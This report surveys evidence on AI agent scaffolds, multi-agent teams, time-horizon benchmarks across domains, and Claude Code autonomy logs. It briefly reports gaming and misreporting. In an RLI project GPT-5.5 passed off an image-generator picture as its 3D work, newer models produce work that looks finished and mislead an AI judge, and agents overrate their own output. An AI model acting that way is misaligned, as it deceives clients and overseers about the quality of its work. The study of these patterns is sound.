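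METR already had time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it used bootstrapping, which resamples the actual results thousands of times, and counted how often each scaffold had the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own scaffold, probably did a little better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

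Claude Code might have needed more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million tokens to 32 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed. METR also read the transcripts of tasks on which the products did unusually badly, and rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces.

Some failures remained. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

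Companies build these scaffolds for interactive work, in which a person looks in, answers questions and redirects the agent. METR's tasks allow no human input, and METR gives this mismatch as a reason not to be surprised by the result. Testing without human input is right for estimating what agents can do alone, but it doesn't show how much Claude Code adds when a programmer checks on it every twenty minutes.

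The result also doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because METR's estimates are noisy enough to hide a moderate difference. The researcher who ran the test thought a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might do better there, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would equal only about four months of progress at the recent rate.

This evidence shows only that two heavily developed products gave no clear advantage over scaffolds METR already had. It doesn't show that elaborate architecture is useless, since METR's scaffold was the more elaborate one in the GPT-5 comparison. Smaller checks with earlier models, going back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, had also found no major improvement.

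### A 28-point gap on GAIA

Other experiments have found much bigger differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require general assistants to browse, read files and reason in several steps. The first was a ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Starace registered predictions, then ran five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each.

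The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the three Claude models, this held for the easier questions, where the gap shrank steadily from Haiku to Opus, but not for the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest, had the biggest gap. GPT-5.5 hardly depended on the scaffold at either difficulty, so the company that trained the model may matter as much as the model's strength.

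The 28-point gap for Opus falls to 14 if the faulty runs count as wrong answers. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other two had the same tools as each other, web search and a text editor. In Starace's statistical analysis, the planner-actor-rater team and the plan-first scaffold have almost the same advantage over ReAct with Opus, so the tools could explain much of the gap. That would still be a gain from architecture, but it wouldn't be evidence for planning or teamwork.

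Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan probably helps more when the model can't reason before acting, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use.

One likely reason scaffolds matter so much on GAIA and so little in METR's test is that the gap between the best and worst scaffolds depends heavily on how bad the worst one is. On a set of simulated retail tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold made GPT-4o fail up to 4 more of the 15 tasks, and that the ReAct version was the worst scaffold for all three models tested. Zhang and colleagues mention a company that raised its agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by removing 13 of its 15 tools. METR, by contrast, picks a suitable scaffold for each model before testing it, so the products had to beat a scaffold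 that already worked.

Replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one can therefore improve results a lot, but only once. Improving a decent scaffold is harder but possible. Zhang and colleagues also cite a project that automatically revised a coding scaffold and raised GPT-5.4's score on command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77%.

### When teams of agents help

People often assume that the next big gain from architecture will come from teams of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated until they agreed. The fourth had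 a leader but also allowed some discussion between the other agents. All five architectures had the same prompts and tools, with matched reasoning budgets.

| Kind of task | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
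| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but the results varied too widely to expect a typical team to make no difference.

The transcripts help explain the two extremes. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a leader assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, and only the third job was necessary. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. None had to wait for the others, and the leader combined their findings.

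Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, the reason for using teams would steadily disappear as models improve. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on the software and command-line tests. But debating teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The term for the threshold also lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. I would treat 45% as a rough description of these tests, which used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

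The paper also reports that teams whose agents worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a leader. These easily misread figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, based on tokens in the transcripts. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

Larger teams also devote more of their effort to communicating. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a team with a leader took about 28. A fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of web development, found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total token use grew throughout. This result identifies a range of team sizes that use tokens fairly efficiently, but not the size that produces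 the best work.

### Better design or more spending?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports the best-known success for a team of agents. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans the research and starts subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which search in parallel and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, this team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. For instance, when asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split the companies between subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

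The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic says its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. It adds that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget, and that most coding tasks involve less work that can be done in parallel than research does.

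So the 90% figure mixes the effect of teamwork with the effect of using more tokens. In a hypothetical example from *PACE* (2026), a team scores 10 points higher than a single agent but uses 3,600 tokens to the agent's 500. With the same number of tokens, the single agent could have made several more attempts and chosen the most common answer. Unless someone tests that, we can't attribute the 10-point gain to communication.

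Teams' advantage over single agents mostly disappears when researchers equalise spending. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), an automatic improvement process raised a single agent's success by 9.7 points and a team's by 11.2, a difference well within chance. The team only tied even with two to three times the computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams across three model families when both had the same number of tokens for thinking. It offers an explanation from information theory. A message can't contain more information about some material than the material itself does, so information may be lost each time one agent summarises its work for another.

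These comparisons are fair to the single agent, but they can miss the reason people build teams. A single agent may not be able to make good use of four times as much compute, because its context window is full or because it has to run searches one at a time. If a team can make good use of the extra compute, some of the improvement should be attributed to the architecture.

Extra tool calls and text also can't explain every gain, because some architectures clearly do better while using less of both. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace found that the ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for the planner-actor-rater team and about 6 for the plan-first scaffold. ReAct also produced more text, but with Opus it still did much worse. The architectures had different tools, which limits what this comparison shows about teamwork.

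METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR finds it by plotting improvement against dollars spent. Plotting a single agent and a team the same way could settle whether the team's design matters. If the two curves coincide, the team is only a way to spend more. If the single agent's curve goes flat at $500 while the team's keeps climbing to $5,000, the design matters above $500, even if it contributes nothing below that. This comparison wouldn't need METR's estimate of what human experts cost, which is very uncertain and greatly affects the horizon. If people need $1,000 for a 1% improvement, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and if they need $10,000, it is $14,400.

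METR has so far used the method to compare models with people, but its contest to speed up the training of a small language model gives some reason to doubt that a larger team of agents would help. Even if an agent does better than a human for $1,000, two such runs don't achieve twice as much. METR compares the work to picking apples, where a second copy of the agent finds that the first has already taken the fruit it can reach. In the contest, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of the training program, mostly by adjusting settings, and the contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". A team of ten copies might only have adjusted the settings faster.

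The scaffold in this experiment gave each agent 32 graphics processors and tools for running experiments in parallel. METR's informal impression was that agents spent their inference budget about twice as fast as with an earlier single-machine setup, and were perhaps slightly more ambitious. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient scaffold would cut that cost but probably wouldn't raise the best result by much. All six models had the same scaffold, yet two made no real progress. In this contest, the model largely determined how far an agent could get, while architecture mostly affected how quickly and cheaply it got there.

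### Will better models absorb the gains?

Many parts of a scaffold exist because a model was bad at something, and they stop helping when the next model is better at it. If this is generally true, each gain from architecture is a one-off that makes an ability available a few months earlier, and the long-run trend depends on models.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, so engineers built a scaffold that periodically cleared the context. When they tried the same scaffold with Opus 4.5, they found that the assumption behind it no longer held. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the general point that assumptions about what Claude can't do become outdated as it becomes more capable.

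Zhang and colleagues argue against this. They say that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them. In their view, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake depends on the scaffold, which controls what information the model receives. They are right that a model can't respond to an error if the scaffold doesn't show it. But their claim that the outcome depends on the scaffold seems too strong to me, because a better model will often find a better way to recover when given the same error message.

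The opposing prediction is that parallel work, memory and checking will keep adding gains, because they do things that a single model call can't, however capable the model is. The clearest evidence is on memory. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. When they switched off the summaries of earlier work, Qwen3.6's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%, because nearly every run overflowed the context window. Switching off the written plan made no difference to Qwen3.6 on those tasks, but it cut the success rate of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 18% to zero. So whether a plan helps depends on the model, as the absorption argument would predict, but almost any model will fail if it runs out of context.

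But Wang and colleagues had deliberately limited the context window to about 65,000 tokens. With the models' full context windows, the commercial and open-source scaffolds they tested needed summaries in only 2% to 5% of runs. Larger windows can therefore remove the benefit of memory too, until agents take on jobs that fill them.

The lasting benefit of parallel work is probably the time it saves. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Subagents also keep clutter out of the main agent's context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a subagent that reads a customer's whole order history, which would be just as long for a better model, and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

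Checking is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams without checks made slightly more. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a scaffold for building applications over several hours, in which one agent plans, another builds and a third evaluates. According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a commentary on Anthropic's work, splitting the project into short sprints became less important between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and more of the effort went into catching missing features. This fits both predictions, since the model now handles some of what the scaffold used to do, but the scaffold is also used for more checking.

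I think the two predictions mostly describe different tasks. As a fixed set of tasks becomes easy for models, they should gradually learn to do what scaffolds now do for them, but a scaffold may always have something to add on tasks at the edge of what agents can do. The GAIA results for the Claude models fit this pattern, since the benefit of a good scaffold almost vanished for Opus on the easier questions and remained large on the harder ones. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one flawed comparison within one family of models.

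A proper test of whether architecture is responsible for a growing share of agents' progress would run the same few scaffolds with several generations of models, on both old tasks and new, harder ones. Nobody has published a test on that scale, so the claim has little experimental support. The evidence suggests that a sensible simple scaffold captures most of the benefit on METR's tasks, and that teams of agents help a lot when the work divides cleanly but can make results much worse when it doesn't.

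### Reading autonomy from the code

All these experiments measure success, but architecture also determines how much autonomy an agent has. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to measure this by reading the code around the model without running the agent. This is cheap, and a dangerous agent can't do harm during scoring.

They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored five features as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

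| Feature | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Developers fix the order of steps | Agents can interact without limit |
| Human involvement | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

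Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never required their agents to consult the user. Three set no limit on how long agents could interact. All ten kept at least some logs.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For actions, however, the score was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to spot in the code. Even when the rule is clear, a reviewer who finds an approval step in the code may greatly overestimate how much people control, because some applications have one agent that consults the user and several others that work without consulting anyone. Reviewers also can't tell from the code whether users read what they approve, or how the agent behaves when something unexpected happens. Cihon and colleagues therefore offer their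 method, which is most useful for assessing the autonomy that developers grant, as a complement to tests of running agents.

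## Tests outside software engineering

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so forecasts for other kinds of work need evidence from those kinds of work. Forecasters also need to separate how well agents do now from how fast they are improving. An agent that fails nearly every task today may have useful successors in two years if scores double every few months.

### METR's cross-domain comparison

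The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which converted public scores on nine benchmarks into time horizons. The data covered science questions, maths contests, programming, computer use, video and Tesla's self-driving software.

The conversion is difficult because most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. In an invented example, a benchmark has one task that takes people 10 minutes and another that takes 40, and an agent scores 50%. METR finds the horizon at which its curve predicts that score. In this case the horizon is 20 minutes, because an agent with that horizon is as likely to pass the shorter task as to fail the longer one.

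METR also has to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When it had only an overall score for a benchmark, it used the average slope from its own software tasks, on which each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a score of 90% on the invented benchmark implies a horizon of about five hours, although neither task takes more than 40 minutes. Horizons estimated from high scores are therefore very uncertain. When METR tried the shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were within a factor of two of its original estimates and usually within 25%.

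Many of the human times were also rough. A METR researcher timed himself on one set of maths problems. For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, he based his estimates on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

AI models had 50% time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest maths and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

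A 50-fold gap is only between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would be a little under two years behind software, which is about the lag METR reports. A difference in growth rates matters far more in the long run. Over five years, a horizon grows about 33,000-fold if it doubles every four months, but only eightfold if it doubles every 20 months.

The agreement between domains is less impressive than it looks, because people tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to run and score. METR adds that benchmark builders may choose subjects in which they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

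### When length doesn't predict difficulty

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That condition failed for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be a poor measure of the model's ability.

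To test whether long videos simply contain a lot of irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects that questions about long videos need about as many reasoning steps as questions about short ones.

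On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with how much the client paid. This surprised METR, because the jobs seemed similar to other software tests on which task length predicted difficulty.

### Computer use, driving and robots

Computer use means operating ordinary programs through a screen, mouse and keyboard. The OSWorld benchmark tests this with simple tasks. *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%.

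Many of the early failures had little to do with planning. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failed attempts it sampled, often after the agent had written down a correct plan. A fault like that could hold agents back for years, or disappear quickly once someone builds a better tool for clicking.

These scores are from 2025, and agents can now do much more on a computer. In tests that the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026, agents worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including 3D design and video editing software. The Center still considered using these programs one of the agents' weakest skills.

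For driving, METR used records of how far Teslas drove themselves before the driver took over. If takeovers happen at a constant rate and the average gap between them is M minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/M). That chance falls to 50% when t is about 0.69M, so an average gap of 100 minutes gives a horizon of 69 minutes. The records could be biased if people use the software only in conditions they know it can handle. METR also thinks Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so Tesla's 20-month doubling time may not hold for self-driving in general.

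Evidence on robots is even thinner. METR gathered data on RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but it assumed that each task takes a person as long as the benchmark's demonstration of it. It also wanted results for individual tasks so it could test whether longer ones were harder. Forecasters who apply the software trend to robots are mostly guessing, and the only physical domain with a measured trend has the slowest one in METR's comparison.

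### Cyber tasks

Cybersecurity has better data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents self-contained tasks in which they have to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its May 2026 paper, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports 80% horizons for agents limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

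In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

Nobody can say exactly how much better, because AISI, like METR, is running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

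AISI has two harder tests, called cyber ranges, in which the agent attacks a simulated company network. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before. The networks had no active defences and the agent already had access when it started, so the results don't show how often an attack on a well-defended company would work.

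AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, close to its estimate of 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks over a similar period. This agreement makes the measurements more credible. But finding flaws in programs requires many of the same skills as writing them, so the cybersecurity result adds only a little evidence that growth extends beyond software.

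### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, differs much more from METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects in 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

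The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

| Record | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% | 6 |
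| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 10, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The latest figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The Opus 5.5 score also appears on Scale Labs' leaderboard. The record rose about 16-fold in 13 months, which matches the Center's estimate of a doubling every three months. The record can't keep rising at that pace for long, because two more doublings from 41.3% would exceed 100%.

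Better scaffolds contributed an unknown amount to the improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the July tests paired newer models with stronger scaffolds. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each deliverable until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center found this useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same scaffold as Fable 5, so the model probably explains most of the difference between their scores. However, Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more.

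Task length doesn't measure difficulty for agents on RLI, where their success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took people longer. Agents failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some that take people hours, such as digital art. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report a time horizon for RLI. A forecast that agents will handle "week-long tasks" by some date may be meaningful for software but gives very little information about freelance work in general.

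### Professional tasks

The projects in RLI come with a clear brief, and the agent never has to talk to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed RLI and two other benchmarks, APEX-Agents and OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do a whole job.

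Scores on narrower professional tests have risen less. On Scale Labs' test of financial reasoning, Muse Spark 1.3 leads with 59.5, compared with 55.0 for Muse Spark 1.1. The top score on the equivalent legal test is 61.6.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used a wider sample of more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US government's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers evaluated AI's performance on these tasks over 60,000 times. Progress was mostly broad and continuous, with little sign of abilities jumping suddenly in a few kinds of task. This supports the idea that growth extends beyond software, but the team chose tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so the results don't cover physical work.

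### Untidy tasks and whole results

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and results that no program can score. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

An automatic check covers only what its designer thought to test, so code can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it. An untidy task also requires the agent to work out what the client wants, and a mistake there can spoil hours of otherwise competent work.

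One RLI project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the model in the right program to catch this.

The Center for AI Safety tried to build an AI judge to do such inspections. It calibrated the judge on earlier models, which human evaluators passed 3.3% of the time, and then tested it on two newer ones.

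| Model | Pass rate from human judges | Pass rate from AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores would have badly misled a forecaster. Between the earlier models and Opus 4.8, human judges recorded about a 2.5-fold increase, while the AI judge recorded nearly a sixfold increase. The AI judge overstated the trend as well as the level, probably because newer models are better at producing work that looks finished.

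METR's scoring programs are more objective than an AI judge, so this doesn't show that the software trend has the same error. But it suggests that human grading is worth its cost. For GDPval, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

### Mathematics in 2026

A popular explanation for uneven progress is that agents' autonomy grows fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check. On such tasks, companies can reward models automatically during training, agents can test an attempt and try again, and users can discard failures. Mathematics supports this hypothesis most strongly.

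Some mathematical answers are easy to check even when they are very hard to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems for which a program can test any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can compare every pair of rows almost instantly.

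Proofs are harder to check, but mathematicians can now write them in Lean, a language that lets software check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains that an AI model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but the software rejects any that contain a step that doesn't follow.

AI has improved quickly at mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, recalls that a few years earlier people were mocking models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, it was big news that AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In an early 2026 interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still considered that a good baseline for AI's abilities. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician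 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In early December, djbinder wrote that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

The Riemann proof was a collaboration, and Alpöge chose the approach and steered the early work. A release by OpenAI on October 6 is better evidence of autonomy. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt and that each solution took an average of three hours' computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

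Even if all 372 count as successes, the model succeeded on only about 9% of the problems. An agent that failed 91% of the time would need constant supervision in most jobs, but in mathematics OpenAI could discard the failures.

But people have to read the proofs that lack complete Lean certificates, and many of the papers run to over 100 pages. Leech and colleagues count such certificates for 42% of the results, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports 127, or about a third. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

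Someone also has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended problem. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers use their coding agents to work on open problems. In some cases, the agents' proofs were valid but solved a different problem from the intended one, because the question had been badly translated.

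Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes the author about 50% more productive, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The author still has to think of theorems worth proving and understand the results.

Physics shows a similar pattern. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a test of 50 unpublished problems, each of which takes a leading physicist about a day. In September, the best models solved about 60%. GPT-6 Astra later solved 49, after it found errors in the humans' answers. Suvrat Raju, who led the project, plans no second version because the next level of difficulty is open research, which he doesn't consider an evaluation.

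### Is cheap checking necessary?

Fast growth does not appear to require work that is easy to check. The record RLI score rose from 6 projects to 99 in about a year, even though evaluating one project can mean opening several files in specialist software and deciding whether a client would accept the work.

The pattern within RLI fits the hypothesis poorly too. Welingelichte Kringen lists audio, images, reports and data gathering as the agents' best categories, yet no program can decide whether a logo is good enough for a client. Programming jobs often fail, although programming is the standard example of work that computers can check, possibly because a freelance client wants a whole working product and passing tests is only part of that. If so, how easy the work is to check depends on the job as well as the field.

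AI agents don't always perform well on tasks that are easy to check. OSWorld's tasks are easy to score, but in 2025 agents' time horizons were still around 50 times shorter for computer use than for software.

The hypothesis can be defended. Skills that models learn from checkable tasks may carry over to other work, and the critic agent in RLI's scaffold provides an easy but imperfect check. RLI's growth rate is also hard to compare with the others, since a percentage that starts at 2.5% can double several times. In November 2026, METR found that models were improving quickly on verifiable tasks but were poor at designing evaluations, which fits the hypothesis well.

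The bigger problem is that progress is also easier to see where work is easy to check. Human experts have to check every RLI deliverable, and much of management has no accepted test. Some of the apparent link between easy checking and faster growth may therefore come from where researchers can measure progress.

The evidence suggests that agents can improve quickly even when their work is hard to check, though easy checking probably speeds up progress. Easy checking matters more for how much autonomy people can safely give agents. An agent that completes 41% of freelance projects succeeds far more often than a model that solves 9% of open maths problems, but its client still has to inspect every delivery to find out which ones succeeded.

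## Usage records and surveys of agents at work

People who give an agent a job must decide how closely to supervise it, and capability tests don't measure that decision. The evidence comes from AI companies' logs of their own products, surveys of people who build agents, and inventories of the agents and tools on the market.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy uses logs from Claude Code and a sample of traffic from the company's API, which thousands of other companies' programs use to access Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end. The API sample covers many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so it analysed tool calls one at a time.

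### The longest turns in Claude Code

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people were returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work, and that newcomers had changed the mix, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

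New users alone could lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length, even if nobody changed how they work. If the number of turns doubles and the new users never start a long one, the longest 0.1% of all turns are the longest 0.2% of the old users' turns, so the new 99.9th percentile equals their old 99.8th. Claude Code was also growing quickly in the autumn, so the longest turns of established users may have grown by more than the published figure suggests.

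### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

These two trends are compatible. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, but those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise their agents, but differently.

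That is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The comparison is also partly between different people. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start.

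Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. About 32% of interruptions corrected Claude or gave it missing technical context, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

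### A million tool calls

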